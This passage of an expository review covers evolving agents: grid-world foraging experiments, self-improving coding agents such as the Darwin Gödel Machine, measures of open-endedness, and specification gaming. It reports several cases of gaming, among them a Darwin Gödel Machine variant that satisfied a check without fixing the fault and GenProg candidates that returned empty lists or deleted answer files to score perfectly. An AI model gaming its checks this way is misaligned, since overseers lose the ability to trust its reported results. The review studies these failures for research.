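| 1,024 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

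Four runs per condition are few, so the researchers ran another 192 on the grids with 128 and 512 cells a side. At any given time, a population that had not yet started mining was about 35 times as likely to start if its agents had a compass (95% interval 14 to 89). It was about six times as likely to start on the larger grid. Both the compass and the larger grid cut the rate of extinction by more than 95%.

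Mining can evolve without the compass. On an island, it evolved in three of four populations without a compass and in all four with one. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that an island is easier because walking straight east or west always leads back to water.

The effect of scale depends partly on the definition of mining. With a compass, land biomass fell by an average of 82% on the smallest grid but only 14% on the largest. If the threshold had been 20% instead of 10%, none of the four largest runs would have counted as mining. A 14% fall in the largest world is probably still far more food than an 82% fall in the smallest. The beach also extends further inland in the largest world, while an agent can carry no more water than in a smaller one. Larger worlds produced mining more reliably, but their populations cleared a smaller share of the land.

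Bejjani and colleagues also asked whether a large world behaves like the average of many small ones. They compared 4 runs on the 512 grid, 16 on the 256 grid and 64 on the 128 grid, so each group had the same total area and number of starting agents. When agents had a compass, every population on the 512 grid evolved mining, as did 15 of 16 on the 256 grid. On the 128 grid, mining was unreliable and many populations died out. They concluded that scale changes the underlying dynamics.

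This rules out simple averaging, but a large world could also succeed because it has more chances to discover mining. If half of all small worlds would discover mining, the chance that at least one of 16 does is over 99.99%. In a large world, a lineage that discovers mining in one region can then spread to the others, but it can't spread between separate worlds. Linking small worlds with occasional migrants would show how much of the effect comes from this spread.

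Other controls suggest that mining evolved and was not already present in the random starting networks. When the researchers cut the mutation rate to a tenth of normal, populations did not develop mining and died out. Starting with 128 agents instead of 8,192 made no clear difference on the 256 grid, because the population grew to about the same size within 50,000 steps.

### Better eyes or worse blindness?

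For the experiments on vision, Bejjani and colleagues filled the world with water and compared sighted agents with blind ones. Both groups had a compass and could attack.

| Cells per side | Biomass held by agents: sighted | Biomass held by agents: blind | Kills per attack: sighted | Kills per attack: blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 37% | 15% | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 512 | 37% | 19% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
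| 256 | 38% | 25% | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 128 | 41% | 35% | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Sighted agents found food much more effectively than blind ones. On the 512 grid, sighted agents spent 26% of their time moving and 53% eating, while blind agents spent 42% moving and 40% eating. The largest grid supported about 63,000 sighted agents but only 23,000 blind ones.

The advantage of sight grows with the size of the world because blind agents do worse in larger worlds. Sighted agents hold about the same share of the biomass on every grid and kill slightly less often per attack on the larger ones. Bejjani and colleagues are right that vision matters more at larger scales, but these figures don't show that larger worlds produce more capable foragers or hunters. The clearest benefit of scale for sighted agents is that results vary less from run to run.

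Kills per attack is also an imperfect measure of hunting skill. An attack kills every agent in the 3 × 3 square in front of the attacker, so an agent in a crowd can kill several without aiming. Blind agents often gathered in dense clusters, and in two of the smaller-grid runs they averaged more than one kill per attack. Sighted agents almost never formed such clusters, so their high rate on large grids is better evidence of aiming.

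Attacking, like reproducing, was a built-in action, so only its use could evolve. When the researchers halved the damage, so that one attack no longer killed a healthy agent, populations attacked much less and spent more time moving and eating. This suggests that agents had attacked because it benefited them.

### Coding agents that rewrite their own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved agents whose abilities are easier to measure because the agents take standard programming tests. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help, but uses a test score in place of the proof.

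The agents are Python programs that direct a language model. The first had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each new agent arises as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed, including results of tests the parent never saw. It proposes one general improvement.
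3. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement.
4. The offspring attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code.

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix real problems in Python software, while Polyglot consists of programming tasks in several languages. Eighty rounds produced these best scores:

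| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last two rows are missing-cause controls, or ablations. The archive seems to matter most, since the version without it barely improved. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and the archive let the search continue from other agents when a change went wrong. A version that always chose the highest-scoring parent reached 39.7% and 30.0%.

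The Polyglot scores come from 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the starting agent scored about the same as before, at 14.2%, but the best evolved agent dropped from 38.0% to 30.7%. The drop is probably due in part to choosing that agent for its high score on the 50 tasks, and its remaining gain of 16.5 points over the starting agent is still large. Three runs of the full system on the smaller Polyglot set averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The full system and the ablations ran for the same number of rounds, but the full system's SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for each ablation.

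(One variant in a side experiment satisfied a check without fixing the fault it was meant to detect, as Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports.)

### What improved if the model stayed the same?

The underlying language model's weights stayed fixed during the run, so the improvement came from the code around it. Evolved agents could view selected lines of a file, replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file, make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best one.

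If these changes are useful in general, they should also help other models. Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used during evolution, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench, the starting agent then scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%. With o3-mini, the scores were 23.0% and 33.0%.

The agent that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini transferred less well. With either Claude model, it beat the starting agent by little more than a point. Switching the starting agent from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its score to 32.0%, slightly more than the best agent from 80 rounds of evolution scored with o3-mini.

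Zhang and colleagues also tested the agent from each run on the other run's benchmark. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. They take these results as evidence of general skill, which is reasonable for the SWE-bench agent but less convincing for the Polyglot agent.

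Improving the code around a model may not help with tasks that need few tools. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that a similar system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, did no better than the model alone on mathematics and science questions.

### Better editors or more survivors?

Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself, because self-improvement is a coding task. The 11-point gap on SWE-bench between the full system and the version with a fixed editor seems to support this argument. Rong He used the public logs of these runs to look for the cause.

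The system usually showed a task picked at random from those the parent had failed. If the edit responded to that particular failure, the offspring should solve that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks. Across 145 edits, offspring solved 8.3% of the tasks shown and 11.6% of the others. The test had an 89% chance of detecting an advantage of 8 percentage points.

The edits may still have been useful, since o1 had instructions to propose general improvements, and an edit that helped equally with every task would show no such advantage. But the average edit in the full SWE-bench run raised the score by only 1.1 points. A typical edit fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six.

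Selection could produce a large gain even if the average edit had no effect. In simulations that assumed this, with individual edits varying as much as in the logs, the median best score was 51%, close to the 50% observed. The simulations also came close for the version without an archive (24% simulated, 23% observed) and somewhat overestimated the one with a fixed editor (44% simulated, 39% observed). Their settings came from the same runs, so they show that selection among good and bad edits is enough to explain the gain, but they don't rule out other explanations.

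The language model's code edits were about as likely to help as to hurt, unlike most of the random mutations in Avida, so selection had much better variants to act on.

Self-editing may have helped by giving selection more working agents to choose from. In the SWE-bench logs, 49% of self-edits produced a working agent, compared with 33% of edits by the fixed starting agent. The self-editors' success rate rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second, while the fixed editor's fell from 42% to 23%. Rong He found no sign that better agents made more beneficial edits. Having more working agents is a real advantage, but a weaker one than the accelerating self-improvement that Zhang and colleagues hope for.

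The replay experiments in Avida showed that an agent's own score can also be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a successor that chooses parents by the estimated success of their descendants. This system outperformed earlier self-improving coding agents on both benchmarks while using less computing time.

### Sharing experience between branches

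The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine preserves useful inventions, but a tool that evolves in one branch cannot pass directly to another. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) remove this limit in *Group-Evolving Agents*. Their system selects two parents at a time, based on their scores and on how much the tasks they solve differ from those solved by similar agents. Each parent then receives the other's past code changes, attempted solutions and failures before editing itself.

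The researchers compared the group system with their own implementation of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Each system produced 60 agents for SWE-bench, where the group system reached 71.0% and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 56.7%. On Polyglot, with 40 agents each, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%.

The rise from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench is a misleading measure of what evolution achieved. Although neither model's weights changed, Weng and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 two-thirds of the way through the run. They also changed models at that point in the older system's run, so the 14-point gap between the two systems is a better measure. The evolved agent also beat the starting agent with every GPT and Claude model they tried.

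Even this gap is uncertain. The older system's score of 56.7% matches 34 out of 60 tasks, but no whole number out of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Unless the score is an average, it may come from an earlier stage of testing with 60 tasks. If so, the gap is only about twice its standard error, before allowing for differences between runs.

Weng and colleagues identified nine tool-level changes that improved performance. The best agent in the group system had eight of them, and the best agent in the older system had five. The older system had also discovered the other four, but in branches that never reached its best agent. Five of the tools in the group system's best agent came from different parents. These results are good evidence that sharing experience helped combine inventions from separate branches.

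The ancestor counts are weaker evidence. The best group agent drew on 17 earlier agents, while the best agent in the older system drew on 9. But an agent that learns from two parents will tend to have more ancestors even if the second parent contributes nothing useful. A control in which agents received experience from irrelevant agents would separate the benefit of good information from the effect of having more ancestors.

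Weng and colleagues tested sharing more directly by inserting bugs into agents and counting the rounds needed to fix them. Over five trials, the group system took 1.4 rounds on average and the older system took 5. Each faulty agent in the group system had a healthy partner, so the result shows that agents can use a working relative's experience to repair themselves. The experiment didn't test whether they can discover a new ability faster.

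### How far the benchmark can be trusted

Zhang and colleagues already thought that SWE-bench tasks had probably appeared in the models' training data. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit that confirmed this for some tasks, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The auditors examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

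A score of 50% or 71% doesn't measure the share of unfamiliar software problems an agent could solve, because some correct answers may come from memory and some answers marked wrong may be correct. Score differences between agents that use the same model are more informative, because those agents share whatever the model has memorised and are graded by the same faulty tests.

Such comparisons can still mislead. Better search tools might help a model apply a memorised solution, and selection could favour code that suits the quirks of the tests. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) warns that these systems are vulnerable to false gains because their evaluation criterion never changes. Tasks written after the model's training ended would better test whether the new tools help with unfamiliar problems.

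Comparisons with human-designed agents are harder still to interpret. Weng and colleagues compare their agent's score of 71.0% with the 71.8% scored by OpenHands, a human-designed coding agent. But OpenHands used GPT-5 and the evolved agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the similar scores don't show that the evolved code was as good as the human-designed code.

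## Open-endedness and the attempts to measure it

Open-endedness is the continued production of new forms or behaviours without settling into a fixed state or a cycle. A population that has produced one innovation may never produce another. In Avida, for example, programs that could perform all nine logic functions had no further reward to evolve towards. Open-endedness is a property of the process over time, so a single snapshot of the agents can't show it, however capable they are.

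In *What's holding artificial life back from open-ended evolution?*, Dolson, Vostinar and Ofria describe a general consensus that artificial systems lack nature's steady innovation. They add that researchers have struggled to fix this because progress towards such a vague goal is hard to measure.

### Why most simulations stall

Some systems run out of things to discover. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) give the example of AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants. New abilities began to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network.

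A population might avoid this if what it produced kept creating new problems. Lisa Soros tested the idea in Chromaria, a world of coloured circles that can reproduce only after finding a place that matches their colour. When they settle there, they change the colours that later agents encounter. She removed three conditions in turn: that agents must meet a minimum requirement to reproduce, that new kinds of agent create new ways to meet it, and that agents decide for themselves how to interact with the world. *The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019) reports that she found strong evidence that Chromaria needs all three to keep changing and producing novelty.

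New problems can also outrun the ability to solve them. Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, represent a society's technology by one string of bits and its needs by another. The closer the match between the strings, the more resources the society earns:

R = C_S × E − C_T × (1 − E)

Here E is the match, from 0 to 1, and C_S and C_T are the lengths of the needs and technology strings. If both strings have 100 bits, a match of 0.8 yields 60 units of resources and a match of 0.5 yields none. Changing either string uses up resources, so a society without any can no longer evolve.

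Selection in this model accepts a change only if it improves the match, so if selection controlled every change, evolution would stop once the strings were identical. Random changes can restart it, but too many ruin the match. Winters and Charbonneau ran 1,000 simulations at each setting, and the vast majority exhausted their resources. Growth continued only when both strings evolved, selection was strong enough, and some randomness remained. The model concerns human technology and depends on an equation its designers chose, but it shows how a system can stall from too much stability as well as too little.

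### Counting what persists

The best-known test for open-endedness comes from Mark Bedau and his collaborators. They reasoned that an innovation that matters will persist, so they attached a counter to every component of a population, whether a gene, a genotype or a group of species. *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) defined total and mean activity. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) then used activity statistics to sort evolving systems into classes.

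In the simplest version, a component's activity aᵢ(t) is the number of time steps for which it has existed so far. The other statistics follow from it:

- Diversity, D(t), is the number of components present.
- Total activity, A(t), is the sum of aᵢ(t) over the components present.
- Mean activity is A(t) / D(t).
- New activity is the sum of those aᵢ(t) that lie between two limits, a₀ and a₁, divided by D(t).

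The lower limit should exclude components that may have lasted by luck, and the upper limit should exclude those that became established long ago. New activity therefore measures components that have only recently lasted long enough to make luck an unlikely explanation.

Suppose four components appear in a population over six steps. W is present throughout, X disappears after step 2, Y arrives at step 3 and Z at step 5.

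| Step | W | X | Y | Z | Diversity | Total activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | – | – | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | – | 1 | – | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | – | 2 | – | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | – | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | – | 4 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 4 |

Mean activity has quadrupled. This could reflect successful adaptation, but a component's counter also rises if the component is useless and nothing removes it.

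### Subtracting the neutral shadow

A neutral shadow is a simulation with the same mutation rate and the same timing of births and deaths as the real run, but the agents that reproduce and die are picked at random. It shows how much persistence to expect from chance.

The result depends on how often individual agents died, which the table above doesn't show. If few died, components in the shadow will also last a long time. For example, one might last all six steps, and another might last three before a third replaces it. If many died, the shadow might still have two components at a time, but none would last more than two steps.

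| Step | Mean activity, real run | Shadow with few deaths | Real minus shadow | Shadow with many deaths | Real minus shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

With few deaths, chance alone produces an activity of 6 in the shadow, so no component in the real run qualifies as adaptive and new activity is zero. With many deaths, no shadow component exceeds 2, so we can set the limits for new activity at 3 and 4. New activity is then 1.5, 2, 1 and 1.33 in steps 3 to 6, at first because of W and later because of Y. Whether the same record of components shows continuing adaptation therefore depends on the number of deaths.

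With real data, Bedau and colleagues find the activity value that is equally common in the run and its shadow, then set one limit just below it and the other just above.

### Three classes of evolution

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Every neutral shadow |
| 2: bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Some runs of Echo |
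| 3: unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

A statistic is "positive" if its average over time stays above zero. It is "unbounded" if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, stays above zero in the long run. A quantity that grows with the square root of time therefore counts as bounded, even though it has no upper limit.

In John Holland's simulation Echo, agents fight, trade and exchange genes, and they reproduce once they have gathered enough resources to copy their genomes. At extreme mutation rates Echo behaved like its shadow, which put it in class 1. At moderate rates, with frequent interactions and a substantial resource tax, it reached class 2. Bedau and colleagues compared it with two fossil data sets, one covering 7,111 families of organisms and the other 3,358 families of marine animals. Both data sets belonged to class 3, and the researchers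 suspected that no existing artificial system did.

The comparison was somewhat uneven. The researchers used no shadow for the fossil record because they assumed that any family successful enough to leave fossils had adaptive value. They also acknowledged that recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, which can make diversity seem to rise. If genotypes are the components, diversity in a simulation with room for a fixed number of agents cannot be unbounded, because there can never be more genotypes than agents.

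### Geb passes the test

Total activity can also grow without bound if mean activity keeps rising while diversity stays bounded. Bedau and colleagues mentioned this possibility in a footnote but had never seen it. Channon (2001), in *Passing the ALife test*, reported it in his system, Geb, and called it class 3b.

Geb's world is a grid of 400 squares, each with room for one agent. Agents grow neural networks from strings of bits, and the networks take their inputs from the outputs of nearby agents. An agent can reproduce with the agent in front of it, kill that agent, turn either way or move forward. There is no fitness function. The first species to dominate always turned in circles while trying to fight and mate at the same time. Its members used one another's signals to keep moving. Some later agents evolved to detect these signals and turn to face the circling agents.

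Channon's components were parts of the genetic rules from which the networks grow, and he counted only rules that an agent would use. In a typical run of 6 million steps and more than 580 million reproductions, mean activity climbed far above the shadow's and new activity stayed positive. The same happened in 17 of 20 runs. In two of the other three, the population almost died out, and in the third, the only surviving species stopped reproducing.

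He then criticised the test that Geb had just passed. The shadow evolves separately from the real run, so after millions of steps it may no longer be a fair comparison. A single component can also make the mean activity unbounded, because if one of 50 components never disappears, it adds 1/50 to the mean at every step. The median would be safer, but Geb's median activity appeared to be bounded after he subtracted the shadow. He didn't trust this result either, because it depended on the same shadow, so he considered the test inconclusive.

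*Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* corrected both problems. The new shadow restarts as a copy of the real population after each snapshot, every 1,000 steps. A component gains a point if it survives to the next snapshot only in the real run, and loses one if it survives only in the shadow. If it survives in both, its score doesn't change, so it no longer gets credit for lasting when random selection would have preserved it too.

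The scores of components without adaptive value should drift above and below zero equally often. No score in the new runs fell as low as −30, so Channon treated a component as adaptive once its score first reached +30. Median activity now kept rising in the typical run, which lasted about 8 million steps. Fifteen of the 20 runs gave this result, three came close to extinction and two stagnated.

### What passing means

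Channon concluded that there was reason to believe Geb's evolution was unbounded. He also cited Stout and Spector, who tried to pass the revised test with deliberately unlifelike systems and failed. Their failure makes a trivial pass less likely but doesn't rule one out.

Dolson and colleagues are less convinced, because they say it is relatively easy to build a system that reaches the highest class without resembling what researchers mean by open-endedness. Activity measures survival, so a gene that selection has preserved unchanged for a million steps keeps adding to its count, just as a gene in a still-improving lineage does. If slightly more than half of all components are preserved this way, the median rises forever, even if the rest do no more than Echo's did.

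This is a serious objection to calling Geb open-ended, although the test also required new activity to stay positive, so preserved genes alone would not have passed it. Channon's results are good evidence that selection kept adding useful genes and retaining them for millions of steps, but they don't show what those genes did. He acknowledges that identifying new behaviours in Geb as they appear becomes impossible in practice, and beyond the first few species he could say only that later ones differed from earlier ones. The statistics also don't establish a capability gain, which would require testing late agents against early ones.

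### Four measures in the MODES toolbox

Dolson and colleagues think that open-endedness is a matter of degree and that a single verdict leaves out too much. Their MODES toolbox measures four aspects of open-endedness separately.

It replaces the shadow with a simpler filter. Researchers mark every individual at one time and count only those that still have descendants a set number of generations later. The length of the filter matters because useless variants also survive for a while. In a well-mixed asexual population of N individuals without selection, the median time until everyone descends from a single earlier individual is 2N generations. For the 3,600 individuals in the EQU experiment, that would be 7,200 generations, nearly half the run. Selection shortens this time considerably, so shorter filters can still work well.

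A second filter uses knock-outs to keep only the positions in the genome whose loss reduces fitness. The four measures then use what remains:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Change | Persistent components that were not in the previous snapshot |
| Novelty | Persistent components that were not in any earlier snapshot |
| Complexity | Useful positions in the most complex persistent genome |
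| Ecology | How many types there are and how evenly the population divides among them |

Suppose the persistent components are K and L in the first snapshot, L and M in the second, and K and L again in the third. M's arrival adds one to both change and novelty, but K's return adds only to change. A population that cycles through old strategies would therefore show continuing change but no novelty. The hide-and-seek researchers would have had to make this distinction by watching.

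The ecology measure is Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each type's share. Two equally common types score 1 bit and eight score 3 bits. If one of two types makes up 90% of the population, the score falls to 0.47 bits.

Complexity is the weakest of the four measures. Because single knock-outs miss parts that have a backup, a fragile genome can appear more complex than a robust one. The filter also lets through some random drift that a shadow would remove. But the measures also work on systems for which nobody can build a shadow. Dolson and colleagues argue that they would suit the long-term experiment with *E. coli*, in which 12 populations have evolved separately for more than 60,000 generations.

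Dolson and colleagues also recommend testing whether a quantity is bounded by fitting several mathematical curves to it and checking whether the best one has an upper limit. Earlier researchers seem to have judged by eye whether a curve was levelling off. The curve that best describes fitness in the *E. coli* experiment has no upper limit. Fitting curves is an improvement, though it still extrapolates from a finite run.

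### Novel but learnable

A random number generator never settles into a fixed pattern, but few people would call its output inventive. Hughes and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that an observer can learn from the sequence of artefacts a system produces, which may be texts, designs or agents. The observer studies the first t artefacts and predicts a later one, artefact T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E stands for its average over any randomness in the artefacts.

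The sequence is novel if, whatever t the observer stops at, a less predictable artefact always lies further ahead:

for all t and all T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence always makes a given future artefact easier to predict:

for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A system is open-ended for that observer if both conditions hold. Some simple sequences show how they work:

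| Sequence | Observer | Novel? | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Estimates how often each value occurs | No, because all later values are equally hard to predict | Only until the estimate settles |
| Repeating cycle A, B, C | Has learned the cycle | No, because the loss is always zero | No, because the loss can't fall further |
| Counter 1, 2, 3, … | Has learned to add one | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
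| Counter 1, 2, 3, … | Always expects the last number seen | Yes, because the loss T − t grows with T | Yes, because the loss T − t falls as t rises |

The last row is a problem because a counter is open-ended for an observer too limited to discover its rule. Hughes and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer. In their example, someone who already knew the perfect strategy for Go would find nothing new in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. A beginner would reach a point where its play was too strange to learn from, and expert players lie between the two.

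They suggest that reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions approached Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation of the data. But open-endedness would then be very hard to find in a simulation, because a deterministic program is itself a computable explanation, and such an observer would eventually predict its output almost perfectly. The definition is more useful with a specified observer of limited ability, such as a human expert with a month to study the system.

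The definition is also strict, since a single additional observation that leaves the loss unchanged violates learnability. Hughes and colleagues therefore offer a weaker version in which the loss only has to be likely to fall. No finite run can confirm novelty, because a less predictable artefact must always follow the last one seen.

### A learned observer

Asking people to predict thousands of simulations would take too long, so Hughes and colleagues suggest using language models to judge novelty and learnability instead. In 2024, Akarsh Kumar, Chris Lu and colleagues introduced Automated Search for Artificial Life (ASAL), in which the observer of simulated worlds is a model that relates images to text.

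ASAL runs a simulation with particular settings, takes pictures of it at intervals and uses a trained model to convert each picture into a list of numbers. It then uses these numbers to compare each picture with the most similar earlier one from the same run. A run scores well if these pairs are quite different, and ASAL searches for settings that raise this score. The score works like the one in novelty search, except that the trained model supplies the description of behaviour. ASAL can also search for simulations that match a written description, or for a set of simulations that look as different from one another as possible.

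With this score, nobody has to decide in advance whether to count genes, species or movements. Noise probably scores poorly too, since a model trained on recognisable images represents different pictures of static similarly. But the score measures only visible novelty. Tierra's parasites changed how programs reproduced, which a picture of the computer's memory might not show, while a meaningless pattern that kept changing shape could score well.

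### Components chosen in advance

Bedau and colleagues identified a weakness in their own test, which they called the emergence problem. It also affects most later measures. Researchers must decide what the components are before they can count them, so the statistics don't directly register a new kind of component. If researchers had counted only types of single cell, for instance, the first multicellular animal would not have appeared in the data as a new kind of thing. Banzhaf and colleagues rank this kind of novelty highest because describing it requires new concepts.

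Bedau and colleagues replied that a major innovation usually leaves traces at lower levels. The origin of multicellular life, for example, would have caused a burst of new cell types, and they saw no comparable burst in Echo. This is a reasonable defence of using the statistics to detect that something important has happened, but they would not identify what it was.

The choice of components can also determine the result. Channon first counted whole genetic rules in Geb, then switched to parts of rules because the rest of each rule often mutated without any effect. He knew before the test that this choice, together with the small population and limited networks, ruled out unbounded diversity. MODES counts useful positions in a genome, which works only where researchers can disable positions one at a time. Hughes and colleagues do not specify the components, but someone must still decide what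 counts as an artefact and which prediction errors matter.

The self-copying programs that arose from random code are a useful test case because no self-copier existed at the start. Compression revealed their takeovers without needing a description of a self-copier. The later detector could find the first one before it spread, but only because its designers had specified what copying looks like. It makes sense to use compression to detect when something has changed and a specific test to find out what.

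A second definition by Hughes and colleagues also uses compression, and they conjecture that it is equivalent to the first under suitable conditions. It requires that later artefacts take more bits to describe when the observer's history is held fixed, and that a given artefact take fewer bits as the history grows.

Populations of language-model agents make the choice of component harder, because agents can change their texts, roles and rules as well as their inherited traits. *TerraLingua* measures the novelty of the artefacts its agents leave. Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* that fixed tasks and narrow metrics suppress the behaviour researchers hope to see in such populations. They propose simulations in which scenarios keep changing and agents and environments evolve together, and they want researchers to welcome unpredictability instead of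 controlling it. They are right that a fixed task can't measure what agents do beyond it. But noise is unpredictable too, so an evaluation would also need to show that an observer can learn something from what the agents produce.

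## Specification gaming in evolving populations

Designers select agents by something they can measure, such as distance covered or tests passed, but the agents that score best may not do what the designers wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but does not achieve the intended outcome. In one of its examples, a robot arm had to learn to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

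That arm learned by trial and error, but evolving populations have the same problem. Lehman and colleagues think digital evolution probably surprises researchers most often when they select for something other than what they intended.

### Bugs, welcome surprises and bad goals

Krakovna and colleagues count it as specification gaming when an agent exploits a simulator bug, as when a simulated robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking. They argue that the underlying mistake is a false assumption about the world, which designers of real-world systems can also make.

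Agents can also achieve the intended outcome despite a bug. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a robot arm to a target when evolution suddenly began taking five times as long. A change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The arm still reached its target by turning its elbow slowly away and whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot around.

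An unexpected solution is welcome when it achieves the intended outcome. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and was pivotal in the game.

Specification gaming differs from a badly chosen goal, where designers get the outcome they intended and then realise that they should have wanted something else. For example, a company might want delivery robots that are as fast as possible, breed them for speed, and find that they frighten pedestrians.

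| | Satisfies the written objective? | Achieves the intended outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Yes | No |
| Simulator bug | Depends on how agents respond | Depends on how agents respond |
| Unforeseen but welcome solution | Yes | Yes |
| Badly chosen goal | Yes | Yes, but the outcome is undesirable |

Krakovna and colleagues place gaming and welcome surprises on a spectrum and say that there is no objective way to distinguish them. This fairly describes borderline cases such as box surfing in hide-and-seek, but other cases are clear, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine variant that satisfied a check without fixing the fault. Researchers can reduce disagreement by writing down the intended outcome before a run and testing for it with a second measure that is not used for selection.

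### Sims's falling creatures

In 1994, Karl Sims described virtual creatures built from connected blocks, whose bodies evolved together with the neural networks that moved their joints. When he first tried to evolve walking, he scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further.

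Suppose, as a simplified example, that a creature's score is the distance its centre of mass moves across the ground in 10 seconds. A uniform column 10 metres tall has its centre of mass 5 metres above the ground. If the column topples about its base, its centre of mass ends up 5 metres to one side, so it scores 5. A creature that walks at 0.3 metres a second scores only 3. Selection therefore favours the column, although it can't move any further after it falls.

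In a 60-second trial, the walker covers 18 metres and beats the column, which still scores 5. But a longer trial only raises the height a column needs to win by falling. A column of height H scores H/2, and a walker with speed v scores vT in T seconds, so the column wins if H is greater than 2vT. This threshold is 6 metres in the short trial and 36 metres in the long one.

| Trial | 10-metre column | 40-metre column | Walker at 0.3 metres a second |
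|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 5 m | 20 m | 3 m |
| 60 seconds | 5 m | 20 m | 18 m |
| 10 seconds, after time to fall | 0 m | 0 m | 3 m |

The last row follows Sims's own solution. He gave each creature time to settle before the simulator began rewarding movement, so creatures no longer gained anything by falling over.

The short trial would also make it hard for walking to evolve. An early walker moving at 0.05 metres a second scores half a metre in 10 seconds, and any column more than a metre tall scores higher. Selection may eliminate such a walker long before its descendants can improve.

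Fixing one loophole can expose another. Peter Krcah later evolved creatures to jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most of the successful ones did jump, but a few were tall towers that scored well without moving. To exclude the towers, he then scored creatures by the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now appeared to jump nearly ten times as high. They had a heavy head on a long pole and scored by toppling head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air.

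### How four exploits worked

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, and candidates that pass more tests leave more offspring. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory gave it a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers, along with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so this version passed. The tests did not check that the output contained the numbers that went in, a condition human programmers take for granted.

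In another GenProg experiment, one candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers. The scoring program then gave every candidate a perfect score. The deletion gave that candidate's lineage no advantage over the others, but it made the score useless for selection.

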